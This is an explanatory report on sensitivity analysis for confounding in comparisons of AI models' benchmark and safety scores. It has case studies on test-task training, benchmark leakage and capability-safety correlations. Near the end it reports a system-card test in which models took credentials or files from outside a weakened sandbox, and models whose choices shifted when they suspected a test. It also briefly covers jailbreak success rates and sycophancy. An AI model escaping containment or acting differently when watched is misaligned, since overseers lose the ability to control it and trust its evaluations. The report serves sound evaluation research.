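The main input is the change in safety training associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the unrecorded factor, divided by the same quantity for the recorded factors combined. It doesn't use the factors' coefficients for the score, so an unrecorded factor ten times as strongly linked to safety training as the recorded ones gets a value of 10. The researcher can use this input alone, which allows any correlation between recorded and unrecorded factors and any effect of the unrecorded factor on the score. The other two inputs are optional limits on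 that effect and that correlation. Adding them makes a result look more robust, but the researcher has to defend them.

Applying their definitions to the panels invented for this report, with the main input alone, gives breakdown points of 0.31 for A and 0.45 for B. An unrecorded factor less than a third as strongly linked with training as the recorded factors could therefore remove the effect in Panel A. Oster's method gives the same panel a delta of 2.63, even at a long R-squared of 1. If the analyst assumes that recorded and unrecorded factors are uncorrelated, the breakdown points rise slightly, to 0.32 and 0.50. Masten and Poirier note that the explain-away and sign-change points are equal, as they are with partial R-squared.

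A cutoff of 1 would make no sense for this measure. The definitions imply that the breakdown point is always below 1 if the correlation between the factors can take any value, so every result would fail.

Diegert and colleagues tested their method on a study by Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, who had used Oster's method to defend the claim that places in the United States with a longer history of frontier life are more individualistic and more opposed to government intervention today. When the controls could be correlated with the omitted factors, the questionnaire findings were no longer robust, but the findings from election results and property taxes still were.

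### A ratio of correlations

Frank and colleagues also keep the comparison with recorded factors and Oster's long R-squared. They first calculate the correlations that the unrecorded factor must have with the treatment and with the outcome to produce a chosen effect and a chosen long R-squared. Then they divide its correlation with the treatment by that of the recorded controls taken together. This ratio is the quantity that Jakiela and Ozier described in words.

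In Panel A, with a long R-squared of 1, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.63 = 0.32 for a zero effect and 0.59 for an effect of −0.30, so reversing the effect again requires a stronger unrecorded factor than reducing it to zero. When recorded and unrecorded factors are uncorrelated, as they are in these calculations, the ratio equals the main input to Diegert and colleagues' method.

Using the new ratio can change whether a published result passes a cutoff of 1. Among Oster's five examples of maternal behaviour and child outcomes, the highest delta was 1.37, for the effect of low birth weight combined with premature birth on IQ. The ratio of correlations for the same effect is about 0.58, which would fail the cutoff. An unrecorded factor would need a correlation of only 0.045 with low birth weight, because the recorded controls together reach 0.078.

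Much of this gap comes from the choice of short regression rather than the new scale. Oster's short regression already included the child's age and sex. Without them, delta itself would be about 0.49. Frank and colleagues consider this dependence a defect of delta, since analysts disagree about which controls belong in the short regression. Their own ratio doesn't use that regression.

Their other complaint, that Oster's measure is only approximate and overstates robustness in small samples, is less convincing. In the 2023 draft they derive delta by multiplying the correction in the simple formula by delta, the same shortcut that gave a value of −1 for Panel A. Oster's general result doesn't rely on it. For birth weight the shortcut happens to make little difference, giving 1.365 where the general result, by their calculation, gives 1.343.

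### Judging how strong a confounder could be

None of these measures can show whether a dangerous confounder exists. A robustness value of 24% is reassuring only if there is reason to think that no unrecorded factor explains 24% of the leftover variation in both safety training and scores. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to propose a cutoff for this reason. They regard 15% as weak support in a poorly controlled study where nobody knows how the treatment came about, but think it could be more convincing where researchers understand that process well.

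Researchers usually judge an unrecorded factor by comparing it with a recorded one, as in the Darfur study. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) treats this comparison as a necessary second step and argues that a claim of robustness becomes much stronger once it rules out the problematic strengths of confounding.

Comparing an unrecorded confounder with a recorded one can give the wrong answer. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong confounders, only one of which was recorded. The regression with the recorded confounder gave an effect of 0.5. Many researchers would read that confounder's strength directly off the regression and assume the same strength for the unrecorded one. The adjusted effect would then be 0.31, which would suggest that the finding was real. This estimate is wrong because omitting one confounder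 distorts the estimated strength of the other. A corrected comparison correctly gives zero, but Diegert and colleagues point out that it assumes the two confounders are uncorrelated, which the bias formula does not require.

The conclusion can also depend on which recorded factor is used for comparison. In Panel A, an unrecorded factor as closely related to safety training as recency is would explain 6.7% of the leftover variation in training. That is just under the 7% needed to bring the estimate to zero, so the estimate stays positive even if unrecorded factors explain all the remaining variation in scores. A factor as closely related to training as capability is would explain 60%, and the effect could then be as low as −1.04, or −0.16 with the multiplier of 1.3. An analyst who wanted a favourable result could pick recency. Cinelli and Hazlett warn about this and ask researchers to show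 that their comparison factor is among the strongest predictors of the treatment or the outcome.

Researchers also cannot use data to choose between the measures. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) observes that the choice mostly follows disciplinary habit, with economists using Oster's method and political scientists and statisticians using Cinelli and Hazlett's. It proposes judging eleven measures by how they behave when the factors researchers record are selected at random. The most popular approach fails this test and several alternatives pass. The assumption of random selection is doubtful for a comparison of AI models, because developers decide what outsiders can record.

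## Newer against older models on MMLU and GSM8K

In one large comparison of AI models, researchers suspected a particular unrecorded factor of affecting the results and found a way to remove its effect without measuring it. The comparison concerns capability rather than safety, but because the answer later became known, it offers a rare chance to check how well a sensitivity analysis would have worked.

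In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked whether newer language models outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. They tested 56 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The models date from 2021 to June 2024. The two main tests were MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K, which has math problems that take several steps to solve.

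### The original regression

The regression equation is

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its main phase of training. Developers rarely publish C, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Small models score at about chance on these tests, so the equation sets accuracy to the chance level, r, until log C reaches a threshold, c. Beyond the threshold, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, and ε is the remaining error. θ, the coefficient of interest, is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. In the terms of the earlier sections, N is the treatment, compute is the recorded control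 and θ is the medium coefficient.

Models from one family share much of their data and code, so their errors are probably similar. The eight Pythia models in the sample, for example, provide less information than eight unrelated models would. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore used clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated errors within each family.

Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, and R-squared was 0.943 for MMLU and 0.901 for GSM8K. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave leads between 5.6 and 7.4 points on MMLU and between 14.6 and 15.8 on GSM8K. A reader could easily have concluded that developers had learned to get more knowledge and better reasoning from the same compute.

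### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had just practised more on the kind of task in the tests, which they call training on the test task. This differs from training on the test data, where the actual questions leak into the training set. A model can practise answering multiple-choice questions without seeing any from MMLU, and the researchers don't regard this as cheating.

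They chose November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by how well it did on benchmarks. In a separate analysis of GSM8K, Scale Labs similarly suggested that developers may have inflated scores by collecting benchmark-like data or by picking the version of a model that scored best.

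Nobody could add training on the test task to the regression as a control, because most developers don't publish their pretraining data. Even with the data, it would be unclear how much each practice counts as such training.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave all 56 models the same additional training before each test, an approach later called train-before-test. They fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematical examples before GSM8K. If this is enough that no model would benefit from more, earlier differences in training on similar material should no longer matter.

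The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap on each benchmark shrank to half a point. The older models were now ahead on MMLU, but neither gap was statistically significant. R-squared rose to 0.989 and 0.958, so compute alone now predicted the scores almost perfectly.

The fine-tuning settings may have suited older models better. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five learning rates on each newer model and used the one that gave the best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. This moved the newer models only from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead.

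In a more direct check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created the advantage they suspected. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, and the gaps fell to 0.6 points. Fine-tuning both groups this way can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on the task.

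Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the form of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model isn't shown a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same questions in the style of MMLU. Using the cloze format for MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead there. Much of that lead evidently came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge.

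The table gives the size of each gap, in percentage points, before and after every model received the same fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
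| Newer and older models | ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Newer and older models | GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Newer and older models | MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older models | MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning worked less well in the last two rows, where the remaining gaps were statistically significant. The practice data may have been a poor match, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but some of the newer models' lead on these harder tests could also be real.

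The same hidden factor can make other characteristics look important. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text outscored those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. These gaps also nearly disappeared after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Without that step, a researcher might have concluded that training on Chinese text improves mathematical reasoning.

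### A different outcome, and a factor that follows from the date

The second regression is a substitute for the long regression, which would keep the original scores as its outcome and add each model's amount of test-task training as a control. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead used accuracy after further fine-tuning on the test task as the outcome. The two regressions should give the same coefficient on N if test-task training raises the score linearly and the fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of that training. The recreated gap is good evidence that the fine-tuning comes close to this on MMLU and GSM8K.

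Calling test-task training a confounder needs some care, because it didn't influence when a developer built a model. Developers adopted the practice over time, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it in their causal analysis as a mediator, a step on the path from date to score. Newer models did score higher, partly because of the training practices of their period. Test-task training is a problem only for someone who attributes the newer models' lead to better use of compute. The algebra of omitted variable bias is the same for a mediator as for a confounder.

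That analysis splits the lead into a part that runs through test-task training and a part that doesn't. On MMLU, the first part was 7.1 points, with a standard error of 1.8, and the second was −0.4, with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K, the two parts were 16.8 and 0.0 points, each with a standard error of 3.2, so the result is compatible with a remaining gap of about six points in either direction. On both benchmarks, the estimate fell to about zero, and there is no good evidence that it reversed.

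### Delta for the original comparison

The calculation of Oster's delta below is new and approximate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not calculate delta. It covers 24 of the models they studied, 15 older and nine newer, and uses MMLU scores from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The Pythia scores are for versions trained on text with duplicates removed. The control is the compute term from the equation above, with the threshold fixed at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the value that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models.

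| Quantity | Value for 24 models |
|---|---|
| Newer models' lead without controls (short coefficient) | 20.0 points |
| Lead at equal compute (medium coefficient) | 12.1 points |
| Short R-squared | 0.331 |
| Medium R-squared | 0.935 |
| Explain-away breakdown point, long R-squared of 1 | 5.9 |
| Adjusted lead at a delta of 1, simple formula | 11.3 points |
| Robustness value | 71% |

The lead of 12.1 points is larger than the published 7.3, partly because five of the nine newer models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family, which did especially well. Applying the same formula to the published lead and R-squared for all 56 models, their compute, and the slope on compute from the smaller sample gives an explain-away point of 6.7, so the smaller lead doesn't make the result look more fragile.

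Equal preparation removed almost the entire lead in the full sample, although an economist would have called the result robust. The explain-away point is nearly six times the usual cutoff, and assuming a delta of 1 reduces the lead by less than a point. If the true lead was zero, test-task training had a delta of about 6, far above the range conventionally considered plausible.

Compute is a poor guide to how closely a hidden factor might be related to model age. Researchers include compute because it strongly predicts scores, but it predicts only 8% of the variation in whether one of the 24 models is new or old. A hidden factor would have to predict 58% of that variation to bring the newer models' lead to zero. A practice that many developers adopted at about the same time could plausibly be that closely related to model age.

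The high R-squared did not rule out an important hidden factor either. The published regression left only 5.7% of the variance in MMLU scores unexplained, but N was a proxy for test-task training, so most of that factor's contribution was already counted as explained. In the 24-model calculation, 6.5% of the variance is unexplained, while a hidden factor that accounts for the whole lead would contribute 18%.

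Oster's multiplier of 1.3 doesn't help set the long R-squared here, because 1.3 times 0.943 is more than 1, and an R-squared can't exceed 1. For the 24 models, a long R-squared below 1 would raise the explain-away point and make the result look even more robust to confounding.

Adding compute lowers the lead, so the sign-change breakdown point is exactly 1 if the size of the bias is not limited, as in the invented Panel B. If the bias is at most three times the estimate, the breakdown point is 3.5. A reader who applied Masten and Poirier's theorem would therefore have guarded against a reversal that, as far as anyone can tell, didn't happen. The explain-away point was the relevant measure here, but its usual cutoff was much too low.

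Using partial R-squared instead would probably not have alerted researchers to the problem, since the robustness value was 71% and few would expect to have missed a factor that strong. The useful evidence came from reading how developers had built the newer models, which suggested a specific confounder that the fine-tuning experiment could then test.

### Later versions of the remedy

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model separately for each benchmark. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Average agreement between two rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores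 after fine-tuning, up from 70%. Differences in preparation evidently distorted many comparisons besides the one between newer and older models.

Zhang and colleagues say the new scores measure a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation. They still recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use. Their method needs training data for each benchmark, which many benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some commercial developers restrict.

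The choice of practice data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose instead using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on the benchmark's own questions. The first stage teaches the format using one question with a known answer. In the second stage, the model answers each remaining question several times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so no answer key is needed.

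Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model, with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation. But models that had learned from the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, which suggests that the method doesn't erase all differences. Practising on the test questions could also inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel repeated the experiment using half of a benchmark for practice and the other half for testing. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

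Train-before-test would be harder to apply to safety scores. Practice data for a safety test might consist of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and fine-tuning on such data is itself safety training. Giving it to every model could remove the difference that a researcher wanted to measure. Teaching only the format of the test, for example with harmless questions, would reduce this risk but would not remove differences in more specific preparation.

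### An experiment on exposure to benchmark answers

Another approach is to control exposure from the start. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this for leaked benchmark information, which is a different problem from general practice at a task. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four values to choose from. The correct value was arbitrary, so no model could work it out from the task. For each pairing of a model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) with one of two programming languages, Singh trained two add-on modules, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest.

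Every task therefore had one module that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, with the same kind and amount of training otherwise. Each comparison was within a task, so easier tasks could not be overrepresented among the exposed ones. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across the four combinations of model and language, and all four 95% intervals excluded zero. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing.

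Rewording the tasks hardly changed the effect, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also renamed the data fields or database columns, the effect was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. A researcher who checks only for exact copies of test questions could therefore miss exposure that affects scores.

These effects are not estimates of how much leaks have inflated real benchmark scores, because Singh repeated each piece of leaked information 32 times in training and the tasks were built so that only that information could help. Each combination had only one pair of modules, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

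## Safety scores and general capability across many models

When researchers compare safety scores, the first confounder they usually suspect is general capability, meaning how well a model does on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A more capable model may score higher on a safety test just because it understands the questions better, and the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Researchers therefore have reason to control for capability, but how this changes the estimated effect of safety training depends on the safety test and on how they measure capability.

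### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety tests track capability. They worry that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They ran their main sample of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, which became each model's capability score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

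Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, where higher always means safer. They repeated this with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models whose compute was known or estimated. The table gives some of the results. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
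|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of groups) | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Jailbreaks with computer-generated suffixes | −0.284 | −0.092 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −0.428 | −0.225 |
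| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.668 | −0.668 |

The capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, so the first three tests track capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety tests were like this. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and somewhat worse on jailbreaks. With 26 models, though, a correlation has to be at least about 0.39 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and only one of the three jailbreak results reaches that.

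Small changes to a test can greatly change its correlation with capability. The Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Dropping the second term and taking the square root of the first reduced the correlation to 0.201. Ren and colleagues prefer to remove capability from the test in this way because they expect researchers to ignore any convention of adjusting for it afterwards.

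If more capable models also tend to get more safety training, leaving capability out of the regression probably overstates the training's effect on ETHICS and understates its effect on jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues didn't record how much safety training each model had, so we can't confirm this from their data.

### Correlations between models and within them

A later study, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite relationship for jailbreaks. It tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, across ten countries and their languages. Each country had 450 jailbreak prompts about local harms, such as fraud involving Korean rental deposits, and 100 everyday requests containing a cultural offence the user hasn't noticed, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. Attack success is the share of jailbreak prompts that produced an unsafe response,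 and cultural sensitivity is the share of relevant responses that pointed out the offence.

Choi and colleagues also gave each model 500 MMLU questions in every language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success and at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity. More capable models were therefore better at resisting jailbreaks, so controlling for capability might lower the estimated safety-training effect in this sample and raise it in the 2024 sample.

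They then removed each model's average and each language's average from the figures. The remaining variation shows whether a model resists attacks unusually well in the languages where its MMLU accuracy is unusually high. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and attack success fell to −0.03, and the correlation between MMLU accuracy and cultural sensitivity fell to 0.23.

Nearly all of the −0.47 correlation therefore came from differences between whole models or whole languages. Models differ in their safety training, data and developers as well as in capability, so the original correlation is poor evidence that capability itself protects against jailbreaks. Subtracting the averages leaves little variation in MMLU accuracy, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so noise may have pushed the adjusted correlations towards zero. The adjustment also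 can't isolate a safety-training effect, because subtracting a model's average removes the effect of any training that is the same in every language.

Two models with similar capability can have very different safety scores. In Korean, the local model A.X-K1 and GPT-5.4 had MMLU accuracies of 82.4% and 84.6%, but attacks succeeded 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1 and 45.3% against GPT-5.4. Attacks on the small French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8.0% of the time, mainly because 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent. Its MMLU accuracy was 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Very weak models can look safe because they can't give useful help, and a linear adjustment for capability accounts for this poorly.

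The relationship can also differ between model families. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on harmless data in nine languages and measured changes in capability and in compliance with harmful requests. Both rose for Gemma-3-1B. For Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while capability fell. For three of the other models, compliance generally fell while capability rose or stayed level. A regression with a single coefficient for capability would average these opposite patterns.

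### Ranking models by safety training

To estimate the effect of safety training, a researcher needs a measure of how much each model received. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used a ranking. The study tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. It included 22 matched pairs of questions, such as how to come off a sedative with ten days' supply left. Each response received an omission score from 0 to 4, where 4 means the model refused to engage. A model's gap is its average omission score with patients minus its average with doctors.

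Before collecting the main data, Gringras registered a prediction that models with more intensive safety training would have larger gaps. The registration included a ranking of six models based on public information about their training with human or AI feedback.

| Model | Registered rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 (least training) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 |
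| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | −0.52 (0.41 without empty responses) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (most training) | 0.65 |

GPT-5.2 often returned empty responses to doctors, so Gringras excluded it from this test, as the registered plan required. Among the other five models, the rank correlation between safety training and the gap was 0.10 (p = 0.475). This does not rule out an effect of safety training on the gap, because the 90% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.85, and a formal test could not establish that the correlation was within 0.30 of zero. With only five models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant.

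The correlation can depend heavily on a single model. Gringras leaves out GPT-5.2. Including it would give a correlation of 0.49 without its empty responses and −0.09 with them. The choice of grader also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the scores in the table, including those for its own responses. When Gemini 3 Flash graded instead, the gap was 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Llama 4, the model with the least safety training.

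A ranking is also a crude measure of intensity. Using the ranks as numbers in a regression assumes that the step from first to second is as large as the step from fifth to sixth. The ranking depends on what developers choose to publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top three places, so the ranking may partly measure capability or budget. The number of safety-training examples, or their share of training compute, would be a better measure, but developers rarely publish either.

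Even with a perfect measure, five models would be too few to estimate delta reliably, because the changes in the coefficient and R-squared used to calculate it would be mostly noise. Two variables unrelated to the score produce an average R-squared of 2/4, or 0.5, with five models, compared with 2/29, or about 0.07, with thirty.

### When safety training changes capability

A large panel with good records can still produce a wrong estimate if safety training affects capability. Experiments on otherwise identical models, described in a later section, have found that safety training can lower capability.

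Suppose heavy safety training directly raises a model's safety score on a jailbreak test by 8 points. It also lowers capability by 5 points, and each lost point of capability adds 0.4 points to the safety score because the model becomes worse at carrying out harmful requests. The full effect is 8 + 5 × 0.4 = 10 points. Comparing models of equal capability removes the 2 points that come from lower capability and gives 8.

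The comparison can also introduce a bias. Suppose that each unit of improvement in training data, which the researcher hasn't recorded, raises capability by 10 points and the safety score by 6, and that data quality is unrelated to safety training. A regression without controls would then correctly estimate the effect of safety training as 10 points. But a heavily trained model can only match the capability of a lightly trained one if something, here better data, makes up for the 5 lost points. If little else affects capability, heavily trained models will have data about half a unit better than lightly trained models of equal capability. This adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, so the estimate with the control is about 11.

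Oster's delta does not reveal this problem. The coefficient rises from 10 to 11, which looks as if the control had removed a little confounding. The long regression, which would also include data quality, gives 8 instead of 10 because it still holds capability fixed, so delta would describe the robustness of the wrong quantity.

One solution is to measure capability before safety training. Researchers can test the base model for many open-weight models, and pretraining compute is a rougher alternative. In the first table, the jailbreak scores correlate more weakly with compute than with capability. We would expect this if safety training had both raised resistance to jailbreaks and lowered capability, but the compute figures cover fewer models and the differences could easily be chance.

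### Fewer independent cases than models

The ten models in XL-SafetyBench received about 45,000 jailbreak prompts in total. But if each model's safety training was the same for every prompt it received, the data contain only ten cases of safety training.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) examines how Cinelli and Hazlett's measures behave in this situation. Its example is a survey of 2,845 Americans in 932 counties, which found more support for climate policies in counties with greater exposure to rising seas. Everyone in a county has the same exposure, so a confounder can bias the result only through differences between counties. Those differences made up just 32% of the variation in opinion that the regression left unexplained.

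The published robustness value, which is how strong a confounder must be to remove the effect, was 7.4%. This calculation wrongly allows a county-level confounder to explain disagreements between people in the same county. Strezhnev corrects it by dividing f, the quantity used to compute the robustness value, by the square root of 0.32. This raises the robustness value to 12.7%, so the original analysis understated how robust the result was to confounding.

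Strezhnev says the simplest remedy is to run the regression at the level where the treatment varies. For AI models, that means using one row per model, with its average score, instead of one row per response.

He doesn't discuss delta, but its formula has a similar problem when the long R-squared is 1. Suppose each model in the invented Panel A gives many responses, and the scores vary as much within a model as between models. An analyst who used individual responses would assume that unrecorded differences between models explain even the variation within a model, and the explain-away breakdown point would fall from 2.63 to 1.15. With Oster's multiplier of 1.3, delta would be the same at the model and response levels unless the cap at 1 applied, because the multiplier adds 30% of the explained variance, which doesn't change.

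Treating individual responses as independent also makes the estimate look too precise. Strezhnev notes that nobody has yet extended Cinelli and Hazlett's confidence intervals to clustered data.

Models from one developer, like the Pythia models in the MMLU comparison, are not fully independent either. A panel might contain thirty models, six from each of five developers, with each developer using the same safety training for all its models. If the errors of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula gives an effective sample size of 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about nine independent models. Hawkins and colleagues analysed 357 models, but all came from six starting models. When safety training varies between a developer's own models, the effective sample size usually shrinks less, and Strezhnev's correction no longer applies directly.

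### What to record, and what to check first

None of these studies contains everything needed to calculate delta for safety training. A suitable panel would record the following for every model:

- the amount of safety training, as a number with the same meaning for every developer;
- the average score on one safety test, with the same grader throughout and a separate count of empty or incoherent responses;
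- capability before safety training, along with other controls such as release date;
- the developer and the base model, so that the analyst can allow for related models;
- the scores from repeated runs, which show how much of the variation is noise and help in choosing the long R-squared.

The short and medium regressions must also use the same models. If compute figures are available for only 21 of 26 models, for example, the analyst should leave the other five out of both regressions. Otherwise the coefficient may move because the sample changed.

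Before calculating delta, the analyst should check whether adding capability raises or lowers the estimate. If it raises the estimate, some reversed effect is always possible at a delta below 1. The next example combines two of Ren and colleagues' correlations with invented ones for safety training, which has a correlation of 0.3 with capability and 0.4 with the safety score. Capability is the only control, the long R-squared is 1.3 times the medium one, and all variables have a variance of 1. The calculation treats the published rank correlations as ordinary ones.

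| Quantity | ETHICS | Jailbreaks that another model refines |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between capability and safety score | 0.822 | −0.428 |
| Short coefficient | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Medium coefficient | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Explain-away breakdown point | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| Sign-change point, bias at most twice the estimate | 1.78 | 0.65 |
| Sign-change point, no limit on the bias | 1 | 0 |

Both results pass the usual test by a similar margin. But the jailbreak estimate, which grew when capability entered the regression, can reverse at a delta of 0.65 even under a strict limit on the bias. Without a limit, the delta at which it changes sign is zero. This is because capability's coefficient in the long regression approaches zero as the true effect approaches −1.43, so selection on capability becomes infinitely strong by Oster's definition and delta approaches zero. The unrecorded factor behind that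 effect would still have to be strong, explaining 96% of the variation in safety training that capability leaves unexplained.

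## Two successive versions from one developer

Most readers see safety scores in the report a developer publishes with a new model, usually called a system card. The report compares the new version with one or two older ones, far fewer models than in the panels above.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In one safety test, testers placed the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that they had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

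The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to interpret. By a standard calculation, each model would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant. The drop from 39% is far too large to be noise in a test of any reasonable size, but it could have many causes.

### What else changed

Mythos 5.1 came out in September, between the two Mythos versions in the comparison, so the drop spans two releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 already described advances in coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning. The table lists some differences between Mythos 5.2 and its recent predecessors.

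| What changed | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws rediscovered | 89.6% | 81.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Estimated time to reproduce teams' biology reports without the model | 15 working days | 8.4 working days (Opus 5.5) |
| Speed of output | up to 30% faster | Mythos 5.1 |
| Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

The first row comes from Pogorelec and the second from *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the speed and mentions better coding, reasoning and vision. The last row is discussed below. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers.

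Outsiders can learn little from the card about how the safety training changed, which is what they would most like to know. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of the training and the summaries in earlier cards.

Two versions of Fable could also score differently on a misuse test because Anthropic adjusted the filters, even if the model's training had stayed the same. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters that block risky requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

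### Why two versions give no delta

Suppose a researcher could quantify the safety training of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 and had a capability score for each. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the short regression, which has no controls, already has an R-squared of 1.

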